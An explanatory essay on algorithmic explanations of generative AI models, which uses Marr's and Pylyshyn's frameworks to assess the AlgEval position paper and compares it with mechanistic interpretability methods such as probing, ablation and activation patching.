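# Algorithmic Explanations of Generative AI

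## Functions, algorithms and circuits

An algorithmic explanation of a generative AI model describes the procedure the model follows to solve a task: what it represents, which steps it takes, and how those steps combine into an answer. Generative models produce text, images or other material. Large language models, a widely used kind, produce text a few characters at a time. Their builders know the code that runs them and can measure how often their answers are right. But this doesn't tell them how a model produces a particular answer, because the answer depends on billions of numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. In 2025 Eberle, McGee, Giaffar, Webb and Momennejad proposed AlgEval, a research programme that would prioritise algorithmic explanations in machine learning.

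The vocabulary predates generative AI models. It comes from computer science and from the study of the human mind, where researchers could observe plenty of behaviour and wanted to know the procedure behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, roughly defines an algorithm as an explicit, step-by-step procedure for answering a question or solving a problem. A function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, is a function that pairs 27 and 15 with 42, whether or not anyone works out the sum. Many different algorithms can compute this function.

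### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave this separation its standard form in his book *Vision* (1982). He used the example of a supermarket cash register, and thought that fully understanding such a machine requires answering three kinds of question about it.

The computational level describes what a machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these rules together define addition, so addition is the right operation for the register.

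An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how a machine computes a function, by specifying a representation and a procedure that operates on it. A cash register, for example, typically uses decimal numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a column exceeds 9. The choice of representation matters because it makes some facts easier to read off than others. The decimal numeral 37 shows how the number breaks down into powers of ten, while its binary form, 100101, shows the powers of two. The representation also affects how hard a calculation is, and multiplication is much easier in decimal or binary than in Roman numerals.

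The implementation level describes the physical parts that run the procedure. A child adding with a pencil may well use the same algorithm as a cash register full of transistors. Marr also mentions a tic-tac-toe machine that Hillis and Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It runs a standard algorithm for never losing the game.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so an explanation can be true and still be at the wrong level. Explaining afterimages, such as the spot you see after looking at a light bulb, requires describing the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations. A network of neurons with two stable states presumably causes the flip, but Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing can depict.

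### Two ways to add 27 and 15

Suppose one person adds 27 and 15 in columns. She adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. In the tens column she adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so her answer is 42. A second person counts up from 27, keeping a tally of his steps, and stops at 42 when the tally reaches 15. If neither makes a mistake, they will give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so an examiner who sees only their answers can't tell which method each person used.

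Their intermediate values differ, though. The column adder gets 12, writes the 2 and carries the 1, and she never reaches 33. The counter reaches 33 on his sixth count and never carries a digit.

Their running times also differ. How the work grows from one sum to another is more useful to know than their speeds on a single sum.

| Sum | Answer | Columns to add | Counts to make |
|---|---|---|---|
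| 21 + 15 | 36 | 2, no carry | 15 |
| 27 + 15 | 42 | 2, one carry | 15 |
| 27 + 95 | 122 | 2, two carries | 95 |
| 2,027 + 15 | 2,042 | 4, one carry | 15 |

Suppose two people add 27 and 15, one column by column and the other by counting up from 27. Changing the 15 to 95 adds little work for the column adder but makes the counter's job more than six times as long. Changing the 27 to 2,027 doubles the number of columns but doesn't change how many steps the counter takes. Someone could therefore work out who was using which method by timing them on well-chosen sums, without seeing their written work.

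We can also tell the two methods apart by interrupting them. If we stop the column adder after her first column, she has the last digit of the answer but not the tens. If we stop the counter after eight counts, he has 35, which is fairly close to the answer but too low, and its last digit is wrong. We can also alter their working and let them finish. If we erase her carry, she gets 32, which is ten too low. If we erase one of his tally marks, he counts one too far and gets 43.

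Marr relied on this last sort of evidence in his own field. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. In 1976, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo vision to explain how the brain matches points in the left eye's image to points in the right eye's. Evidence from human perception persuaded them that the brain did not use it, and similar evidence supported a second algorithm that they published in 1979. Both algorithms were based on the same computational theory.

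### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of *Computation and Cognition*, distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce that behaviour by the same algorithm. The column adder and the counter are only weakly equivalent. Pylyshyn makes the same point in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) with computers, which do sums using binary codes and shift operations that schools don't teach. Such a program gets every sum right but does not explain how people add.

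Whether two systems run "the same algorithm" depends on which operations count as single steps. When the counter goes from 29 to 30, he carries if he has to work out the new digits, but not if moving to the next number is a single step for him. Pylyshyn addressed this by tying every algorithm to a functional architecture, the set of operations that a system performs as single steps. He held that no description of a process is neutral, since each depends on some such set. He also repeated a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem-solving. An analyst who picks steps that are too large misses the work done inside them, and one who picks steps that are too small sees a string of seemingly arbitrary choices, because the reasons for them lie in a larger plan.

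Pylyshyn proposed a practical test for comparing procedures, called complexity equivalence. It is based on how the number of steps changes with the input, rather than on the total, which depends on the machine. Combining a fixed sequence of steps into one larger step preserves this pattern, but combining a loop into one step changes it, because the number of iterations depends on the input. His example is looking up a symbol in a table. A machine that can fetch any stored symbol by its name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, which keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, can imitate the lookup, but its steps increase as the square of the number of entries. Pylyshyn would not count the two machines as running the same algorithm, even though their results are identical.

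He treated the test as necessary but not sufficient. Many sorting methods take a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* for *n* items, yet they respond differently to other features of the list, such as how widely the values spread. He also admitted that computer science had no well-developed theory of when two algorithms are the same, and that which operations count as basic depends partly on one's theory. Strong equivalence was therefore a standard to aim for using whatever evidence was available, since it could not be observed directly.

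Pylyshyn describes a 1966 experiment by Sternberg in which people memorised a few letters, saw one more letter, and pressed a button to show whether it was in the set. Response times rose linearly with the size of the set, which suggests that people check the letters one at a time, though they aren't aware of doing so. If they stopped when they found a match, response times should rise about twice as steeply when the letter was absent, because they would then have to check the whole set. Sternberg found the same slope whether the letter was present or absent. The natural interpretation is that people check the whole set even after finding the letter, although Pylyshyn notes that disagreements persist.

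The time a system takes to answer can reveal how it represents information, as well as what procedure it uses. In *Mind Body World*, Dawson (2013) compares a table of road distances between towns in Alberta with a map of the same towns. The table gives the distance from Edmonton to Fort McMurray (439 kilometres) at a glance, but working out the compass direction from it takes a lot of computation. The map shows the direction at a glance, but working out the distance takes more computation. A system that answers quickly about distances and slowly about directions is probably using something like the table.

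Mistakes also gave evidence of how people solve problems. Pylyshyn cites models of children's subtraction, by Brown, Burton and others, that were based only on wrong answers. The researchers explained errors that looked random and careless by supposing that subtraction involves many small, detailed rules, some of which a given child had wrong. A more direct method is to ask people to think aloud while they work. Pylyshyn thought well of this method for slow, deliberate tasks, but noted that people leave out steps and sometimes give a tidy justification afterwards instead of reporting what they did.

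Even a perfectly reliable pattern can mislead people about its cause. Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses, usually a double pulse before a single one, but in the reverse order after one particular signal. Someone could easily build a second box that produces the same pattern without learning anything about the first. The original box was sending English words in Morse code, and the pattern came from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German words instead, the pattern would disappear. This seems to me the most useful of his examples for anyone studying a machine that has learned from human writing, because a regularity in its output may come from the writing rather than the machine.

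Some psychologists doubted that any of this could work, arguing that behaviour alone cannot decide between two models that behave alike. Pylyshyn replied that there are different kinds of behaviour. A model has to reproduce a person's answers, while response times and spoken reports are evidence about how the person reached them. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* takes a harder line, concluding that research into the procedures of human thought has to be done together with research into the brain processes that realise them. That is difficult with people, but in an artificial network researchers can record every internal number and change any of them.

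### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the basic design. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

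The vector at each token position works like a running total. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the vector *x* at one position and does two things in turn:

*x′* = *x* + (output of the attention heads)

*x″* = *x′* + (output of the feedforward layer)

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head scores that position and each earlier one by multiplying the current position's query with their keys. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, then transforms that average and adds it to the stream. Keller and Eisenmann give the example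 of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

The feedforward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies the outputs by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons.

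After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software generates all of the model's output by repeatedly picking one token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

The loop lets a model run longer procedures than a single pass allows. One pass goes through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question. If a model added 27 + 95 by making ninety-five counts in sequence, and each count took up a layer, a model with forty layers could not finish in one pass. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, later passes can read it, and the chain of steps can grow with the length of the text. Written reasoning is therefore extra computation as well as something for people to read. Developers now train models to produce such text before they answer, and Keller and Eisenmann report that it improves performance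 on tasks involving logic and relational reasoning. As with people thinking aloud, the text may not be a faithful record of the computation.

For inputs with the same number of tokens, a standard transformer does the same amount of arithmetic in one pass whether a sum is easy or hard. The time for a single pass is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm the model uses, though the length of its written reasoning can still vary with the problem.

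Marr's levels fit a transformer a little awkwardly. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people understand the hardware well, that the code is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and that developers choose the training objective. Yet models acquire abilities that none of these facts predicts. The code is an algorithm, but the same code runs whether the model is adding numbers or translating French, and it ran before training, when the model could do neither. An algorithmic explanation of addition has to describe the procedure that the code carries out with the learned weights.

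We don't yet know how closely that procedure will resemble anything familiar. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use symbolic systems such as logic and grammar to describe the problem at Marr's computational level, and place the network's own representations and processes at the algorithmic level. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between a network that implements a traditional symbolic system and one that works so differently that symbols have no place in the explanation.

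### Ways of studying a trained network

Behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without examining its internals. It usually uses a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Some tests instead change one detail of a question to see whether the answer changes. Keller and Eisenmann describe one by Ullman (2023), based on a classic test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about its contents. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could pass the original test but still give the false-belief answer to the new version, which is evidence against the idea that it reliably tracked what the character knew. A later study by Pi and colleagues found that many such errors went away once the text spelled out what transparency implied.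 Perhaps the model could represent beliefs but lacked the knowledge that people can see into a transparent bag. Changing the inputs narrowed the possible explanations but did not establish which was correct.

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour through its internal activations, its weights (the numbers learned during training) and the causal roles they play. Much of this work looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. A circuit for two-digit addition might consist of a handful of attention heads and feedforward layers. Finding it would show which components perform the addition, but researchers would still have to establish whether they add column by column.

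Linear probing is a common tool. A researcher collects activations from many runs and trains a classifier to predict some property of the input from a weighted sum of those activations. For addition, the property might be whether the units column produces a carry. If the classifier succeeds on new sums, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

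Ablation tests whether a network uses a component for a particular task. The researcher removes the component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and checks which abilities suffer. If accuracy dropped only on sums with a carry, that would suggest the component helps with carrying. But ablation can mislead. Other components may make up for the loss, and the removal may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use, in which case the damage is weak evidence of what the component normally does.

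In activation patching, a more delicate method, the researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another input. Griffiths and colleagues point out that causal interventions on representations are impractical in humans. Suppose the researcher takes an activation from 21 + 15, which has no carry, and inserts it into a run on the earlier sum, 27 + 15. If that activation represents only the carry, and the rest of the network adds in columns, the model should now answer 32. An answer of 36 would suggest that the activation contained information about the whole of the other sum, and an answer of 42 would mean that this replacement didn't change the answer. The prediction of 32 comes from a hypothesis about the procedure the model follows. Causal abstraction, a formal account of when a network matches a simpler algorithm,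 extends the same kind of test to every step of the procedure.

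## The case for studying the algorithms models use

Researchers can test claims about a network's algorithms more directly than psychologists can test claims about people, but that doesn't settle whether the work is worth their time. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) argue that the work is worthwhile in *Position: We Need an Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A position paper argues for what a field should do and doesn't have to report new results, although this one includes a small study of how a language model finds routes between rooms.

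Eberle and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. Generative models solve tasks by following procedures that they learned in training.
2. Test scores do not reveal those procedures, and neither do circuits studied in isolation.
3. Knowing the procedures would help developers build models that are more reliable, more efficient and better designed.
4. The field has neglected this work, mostly in favour of scale: larger models, more data and more computing power.
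5. Machine learning researchers should therefore give it priority.

### Whether models learn procedures

Eberle and colleagues use the usual definition of an algorithm. Every trained model follows an algorithm by that definition, because its software does a finite amount of arithmetic with fixed weights. A table of memorised answers would count too. The claim that a model follows an algorithm is therefore substantial only if the procedure is much shorter than a list of the model's answers and also works on inputs the model has never seen.

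Some small networks follow procedures like this. Eberle and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues (both 2023) on networks that learned modular arithmetic. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The networks represent numbers as points on a circle and combine them with simple trigonometry. Researchers have found more than one algorithm of this kind.

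Large language models are harder to judge. In principle, a big enough network run in a loop can carry out any algorithm, but kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in neuroscience and computer science, points out that nobody knows how much of that range training explores. Eberle and colleagues cite some evidence that models combine simple operations into larger ones, and other evidence that they keep failing at tasks that require this. Their case doesn't depend on finding elegant algorithms, because users would also want to know if a model relied on memorised answers.

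### What scores and components leave out

Someone who adds column by column and someone who counts up can both get a perfect score on an addition test, so a single score isn't enough to identify the algorithm used. Eberle and colleagues make a more debatable claim about circuits, that interpretability research has found many separate mechanisms but has no good theory of how they work together.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly argue that divide-and-conquer explanations fail to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this kind of understanding. But they recommend mechanistic interpretability, which Eberle and colleagues think focuses too much on low-level parts. The two groups may disagree more about what to call the research than about the research itself. If researchers have tested what each part of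 a circuit does and how the parts combine, the circuit is already close to an algorithmic explanation. The criticism by Eberle and colleagues is therefore only safe to apply to circuits studied "in isolation".

A more basic objection is that there is nothing left to discover. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) don't mention AlgEval, but they reject the idea that nobody understands neural networks. They argue that people designed and built the networks, and know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function that training asks them to approximate. Networks behave in ways that experts can't predict, but so do pendulums and databases. Guest and colleagues think that saying nobody understands neural networks helps to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

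The things they list belong to Marr's computational and implementation levels, and kripken replied that the algorithmic level between them is still mostly unknown. He asks us to imagine playing for money against a conventional chess program. We know that it plays chess, and the computer is in front of us, but neither fact helps us win. If we learned that the program only looks three moves ahead, we could set a trap that takes four. If it only used memorised positions, we could beat it by playing odd moves until it reached a position it hadn't stored. The developers of a chess-playing network choose its arithmetic and show it examples of good moves, but they don't specify whether it memorises or calculates.

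Guest and colleagues also ask why understanding one artificial neuron shouldn't amount to understanding thousands. A single neuron does roughly the same calculation as logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. As kripken notes, logistic regression can't pick out the legal moves in chess, while large networks play at expert level. He compares networks to large collections of billiard balls. Each ball obeys simple rules, yet physicists learned a good deal from statistical mechanics about how the collections behave.

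He concedes that part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". He seems to me right on the practical question. We can know what a model is for without knowing which procedure it uses, and the procedure affects where it will fail.

### A vocabulary and a grammar

AlgEval describes algorithms using a vocabulary of algorithmic primitives, the basic operations from which larger procedures are built, and a grammar of the ways they combine. Eberle and colleagues say that most primitives should be useful across many kinds of task. Examples from earlier research include retrieving a stored fact, detecting a repeated item, and increasing or decreasing attention to a particular item.

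Suppose a model has to continue "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Wang and colleagues (2023) studied sentences like this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found a circuit that completes them. Roughly speaking, some attention heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others reduce attention to it, and others copy the remaining name, "Anna". Each operation could be useful in other tasks. The order also matters, because the model has to detect the repeated name before it can suppress it.

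It is unclear how small a primitive should be. Eberle and colleagues mention studies in which transformers appear to carry out whole machine learning methods, such as a technique for learning from successive predictions. They leave open whether these methods are primitives, combinations of smaller primitives, or both. Pylyshyn's functional architecture was meant to settle this kind of question. AlgEval has no similar rule, so two laboratories could propose different vocabularies for the same model with no agreed way to choose between them.

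One existing vocabulary is RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A programmer can nest a few of these operations to reverse or sort a sequence. Such programs show what a transformer could do, but a trained one may work differently. Eberle and colleagues don't think RASP can yet explain real-world models.

The programme has seven research questions:

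- Which algorithms can generative models learn, and how does this depend on their size, their training data, further training for particular uses, and examples in the prompt?
- Can anyone prove that a model has a given algorithmic ability?
- How can developers build multi-agent systems, in which several models work together, that carry out a chosen algorithm?
- How can they make an algorithm the goal of training?
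- How can researchers build a shared repository of algorithmic abilities?
- How do models select and combine these abilities when given a task?
- Which designs would guarantee that a model has a particular ability?

Three of these questions are about building systems rather than explaining them. A developer could train a model to follow a chosen algorithm without knowing how any existing model solves the task, so progress on those questions wouldn't necessarily produce explanations.

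The method has five steps. First, researchers start a library of primitives, drawing on known algorithms and on what they observe in models. Second, they collect simple tasks that need particular primitives. One such task is copying a sequence in which no token repeats. Another is induction, in which the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model should predict "B" next.

The third step is to build a library of mechanisms, which are the arrangements of attention heads and other components that carry out each primitive, along with the tools for finding them. Several mechanisms may carry out the same primitive. Researchers then study how primitives combine across layers and over the course of a written answer, and whether the same combinations appear in other tasks and models. Finally, they use ablations and other interventions, backed by statistical tests, to check what each primitive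 contributes. They add any new primitives to the library.

In the room study, Eberle and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity with known search algorithms to test a hypothesis about a whole procedure. Stanford's course CS/MS&E 331 (2025) taught the paper with a different list of five steps, which puts this kind of test first. Students name candidate algorithms, compare them with the model's behaviour and internals, verify the mechanisms, connect the results to theory, and use them to improve models. These steps are closer to a plan for a single experiment, while the paper's own list describes how to build shared knowledge.

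Collecting the simple tasks takes some care because few tasks require one particular primitive. For example, a model might copy a short sequence by recalling similar text from its training data. Success at the task would then be weak evidence that the model has the primitive, so much of the evidence has to come from the interventions.

### Good algorithms and true explanations

Eberle and colleagues also propose criteria for evaluating algorithms:

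| Criterion | What it asks for | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Reliable, consistent pairing of inputs with outputs | The explanation, if it must match the model's answers; the algorithm, if it must give correct ones |
| Optimality | The most efficient solution | The algorithm |
| Minimality | Low complexity | The algorithm |
| Clarity | A form that people can clearly understand | How useful the explanation is |
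| Run-time efficiency | Enough speed to work at scale | The algorithm |

They offer the list as a basis for both evaluating and developing algorithms, and I think it conflates the two tasks. If a model adds by counting up, then "it counts" is the true explanation, even though counting to 95 is slow and an engineer would prefer column addition. The criteria of optimality and run-time efficiency would favour the false explanation, that the model uses column addition, because column addition is the better algorithm.

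Minimality can help researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well, but training may have produced a messy algorithm, and a very clear explanation can still be false.

Fidelity is the only criterion that bears on whether an explanation is true, but it only requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model for the same inputs, which Pylyshyn called weak equivalence. An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning it should match what the model does when researchers change its internal activity. The criteria don't include faithfulness, although the ablation step partly tests it.

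### Benefits shown and hoped for

Eberle and colleagues expect algorithmic explanations to bring many benefits, but usually say that these explanations "could" or "can" bring them. In their own experiment, they study how a model works and don't try to improve it.

The most plausible benefit is finding a model's weak points. The chess example shows how this might work, though people wrote that program by hand. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) also connects the study of learned algorithms with reliability and safety, but it describes this as something that will matter in future and does not report it as a result.

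Sample efficiency, which means learning as much from less data, is still a hope. The closest evidence that Eberle and colleagues cite is work by Gandhi and colleagues and by Lehnert and colleagues (both 2024), who got models to search for solutions in their written output, exploring options and backtracking. The researchers supplied the search procedure rather than discovering one inside an existing model, so the work supports teaching algorithms to models more than explaining the algorithms models already use.

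The hope for lower emissions rests on the same reasoning, that better algorithms would need less training and fewer attempts per answer. Eberle and colleagues write that a single interaction with GPT-3, a 2020 model, can use half a litre of cooling water and emit as much carbon as five gallons of petrol when the problem is hard. The petrol figure is hard to believe for one exchange, since five gallons hold roughly 170 kilowatt-hours of energy. Even if it were right, we still wouldn't know how much an algorithmic explanation would reduce emissions.

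Theorists have proved, for example, that transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps. But these proofs are about what a type of network can do. To guarantee anything about a model in use, researchers would also have to establish which algorithm that model learned, and Eberle and colleagues describe theory and interpretability research as disconnected.

The benefits for multi-agent systems are further off. Eberle and colleagues say that developers often assemble these systems from popular ideas in psychology, without a systematic theory, and that the systems use a lot of computation. Understanding each model better might help, but a group's behaviour also depends on the messages its members exchange, and the paper's experiment examined models working alone.

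The paper also suggests that researchers could trace unfair behaviour to a particular primitive, a combination of primitives or a whole algorithm. Knowing which of these is responsible would help anyone trying to fix the problem, but the paper doesn't report a case where this has been done.

### How neglected the work was

Eberle and colleagues call studies of the algorithms that models use "sparse", and say that theory is almost entirely lacking. They don't count the studies or compare the total with other areas of research, but their references include well over a dozen relevant papers, on modular arithmetic, factual recall, optimisation and other subjects. Their claim about theory is too strong, because they also cite theoretical work on which formal languages transformers can learn and on the shortcuts transformers find when imitating simple machines.

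A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Much of this work was about small networks or what transformers could do in principle, and less of it was about how large models trained on ordinary text solve problems. Eberle and colleagues also said that nobody had systematically studied the algorithms that emerge in written reasoning, probably because training models to reason this way was new.

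Researchers have since started to fill these gaps. *AlgoTrace* (2025) examines recurring operations in models' reasoning. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests candidate algorithms much more broadly than the room study did. It uses hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce visible symbols. Several standard algorithms can predict the next symbol from the visible symbols alone. The paper compares 12 language models with these algorithms on 75 versions of the prediction problem.

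The researchers then looked inside the models for traces of the algorithms and intervened on those traces to see whether they affected the predictions. The models used different algorithmic representations for different versions of the problem. Some earlier layers contained information that an algorithm would need, but later computation didn't use it. A researcher who stopped after finding that information could have wrongly concluded that the model was using the algorithm.

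### Scale as a rival

Eberle and colleagues present AlgEval as a possible alternative to scaling. They argue that good training data is running short, that computing costs are rising, and that returns from scale are diminishing. They point to brains as proof that a system can learn with far less data and energy.

Overall progress in AI wasn't slowing at the time, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated), it tracks the best score over time:

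| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |

Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year.

These scores don't refute the claim about diminishing returns, because they measure what models can do, not the resources each gain required. The index also can't separate gains due to size or data from gains due to other changes, such as training models like o1 to reason in writing before they answer. Eberle and colleagues discuss this approach as a shift away from simply enlarging models, and cite a study by Snell and colleagues (2024) which suggests that it can be a better use of resources. So returns from size alone may have been diminishing while models kept improving quickly.

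But that wouldn't make algorithmic explanation a substitute for scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities, and don't need to for the model to have them. If understanding is optional, a slowdown in scaling might push developers towards other methods that don't require it.

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. This is a problem for AlgEval's goal of designing networks around particular algorithms, but much less of a problem for explaining what a trained network does, since a network that learned everything from data still uses some procedure. If models keep getting more capable while people's understanding of them doesn't improve, the safety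 case for explaining them gets stronger.

### From useful to a priority

Algorithmic explanations may be valuable and neglected, but they should come first only if the work is feasible and more useful than what researchers would otherwise do.

The feasibility of this research is disputed. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that years of looking inside models have given little insight into their behaviour because the approach rests on a flawed assumption. It notes that researchers at Google DeepMind had just moved away from sparse autoencoders, their leading tool for interpreting a network's activity. At about the same time, however, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more interpretability research and was optimistic about the next five to ten years. Eberle and colleagues might take the commentary as a reason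 to start from hypotheses about algorithms, but AlgEval relies on many of the same methods for examining a network, and the procedures it finds must be simple enough for people to follow.

Eberle and colleagues also have to explain why one of Marr's levels should come before the others. An earlier position paper by Vilas and colleagues (2024) called for attention to all three. Eberle and colleagues agree that all three matter, but think the algorithmic level needs special attention and fits long traditions in computer science. This is a reason to put more people on neglected work, but it doesn't establish how many to move or which other projects they should leave.

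Claims like this are hard to settle. Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, audited 191 position papers, including this one. They point out that a reviewer can run an experiment to check whether a benchmark is faulty, but has to judge the long-run course of research to assess a claim about what the field should prioritise. Only one of the 191 papers explicitly stated what would undermine its position.

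Yang and colleagues also looked at a small, hand-picked set of papers that changed the direction of machine learning. These papers usually gave other researchers something new to build on or test, such as a benchmark or a measurement method. AlgEval comes with a method and a worked example, but researchers still have to build its libraries of primitives and mechanisms.

Researchers could fairly test whether studying models' algorithms deserves priority by giving one team an algorithmic explanation of a model and another team the same amount of time to study the model's outputs. Both teams would then predict which new inputs the model will get wrong. If the explanation rarely helped, the case for putting this work first would be much weaker.

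## How algorithmic explanation differs from mechanistic interpretability

Eberle and colleagues accept that AlgEval overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, and the two share many tools. But they want researchers to start with a hypothesis about a model's algorithm, whereas mechanistic interpretability often starts by exploring the network without one. They also want to explain procedures, and think mechanistic interpretability concentrates on low-level circuits. They doubt that AI systems can replace people in this research.

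### Hypotheses or exploration first

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model adds. Working top-down, she would list candidate algorithms, such as column addition and counting up, identify the intermediate values each one needs, and look for those values in the network. Working bottom-up, she would first find out which components matter and what they respond to, then ask what procedure they form.

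Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the bottom-up approach in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He admits that it looks like a strange choice, since it puts off the questions people care about. But he argues that top-down researchers can easily find evidence for a wrong hypothesis, because much of what a network computes is correlated with it. For example, image-recognition networks contain detectors for dog heads, but the layer just before has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe for dog heads would succeed on that earlier layer, and a researcher looking for a dog-head detector would wrongly think she had found one. In the same way, a probe for the carry in a sum might succeed on a layer that contains only the two units digits.

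Olah would rather begin with circuits small enough that researchers can settle claims about them by mathematical reasoning. He hopes they can later break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits. He doesn't want everyone to work at that level forever, and expects much of the exciting work to be building abstractions on top of circuits. Programmers similarly rarely think in machine instructions, but can reduce a program to them when they need to check something.

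Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, add that testing one hypothesis against another works best when the truth is probably among them. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. In a young field, they would look for patterns, like the cells Robert Hooke saw through his microscope, that are too detailed to come from chance or the instrument. The pattern also has to come from the network. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision, can look impressively structured only because the image is, which is the same problem Pylyshyn's Morse code box raised.

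Eberle and colleagues reply that nobody can look at data with an "innocent eye". They take this idea from Gershman's *Just looking* (2021), which is about neuroscience and came out two years before Olah's essay. Gershman argues that what people notice depends on the concepts they already have. One of his examples is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges. They had spent hours on one cell without success when it fired as they slid a glass slide into place, because the edge of the glass cast a faint moving shadow on the retina. They weren't testing a particular hypothesis, but Gershman doubts that they could have discovered edge detectors without knowing what an edge was.

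He also doubts that "edge detector" is the right description. Hubel and Wiesel noticed that some of these cells fire less when the edge extends beyond the region the cell normally responds to, which is odd behaviour for an edge detector. In 1999, Rao and Ballard proposed that the cells signal errors in the brain's predictions, and that they fire less for a long edge because it is easier to predict than a short one. They reached this idea by considering the problem the brain has to solve.

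Gershman thinks automated analysis doesn't avoid the difficulty. A 2015 study of the auditory cortex used a method its authors called "hypothesis-free" and found components that responded to pitch, speech and music. The researchers could recognise these because they already had the concepts. If a component had matched nothing they knew, they couldn't have told whether it was a discovery or garbage.

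This shows that observers need concepts, but not that they should choose a candidate algorithm before they start. Gershman acknowledges that an analysis can produce hypotheses nobody had thought of. He worries that researchers will miss things they have no concept for, while Olah worries that they will see what they expect. Both problems can occur in the same project. Eberle and colleagues recommend combining hypotheses with bottom-up tests, and the best-known circuit study had already done something close to that.

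### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

People who work on mechanistic interpretability often say that they are looking for algorithms. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) write that the field aims to "discover, understand, and verify the algorithms that model weights implement". The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic, includes exercises on how networks "implement algorithms at the parameter level". *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, describes the goal as recovering a model's "internal algorithm" and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers are working on it. The page also lists a paper on finding circuits that Eberle co-wrote.

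Wang and colleagues found the circuit that completes "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". They generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They chose the task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it:

1. Find all the names so far (Anna, Tom, Tom).
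2. Remove any name that appears twice (Tom).
3. Output the name that is left (Anna).

So they started with a candidate algorithm, then worked backwards from the model's output to find the attention heads responsible, using a method they called path patching. Path patching resembles activation patching but replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network, so it can separate the head's direct effect on another component from effects that pass through other heads.

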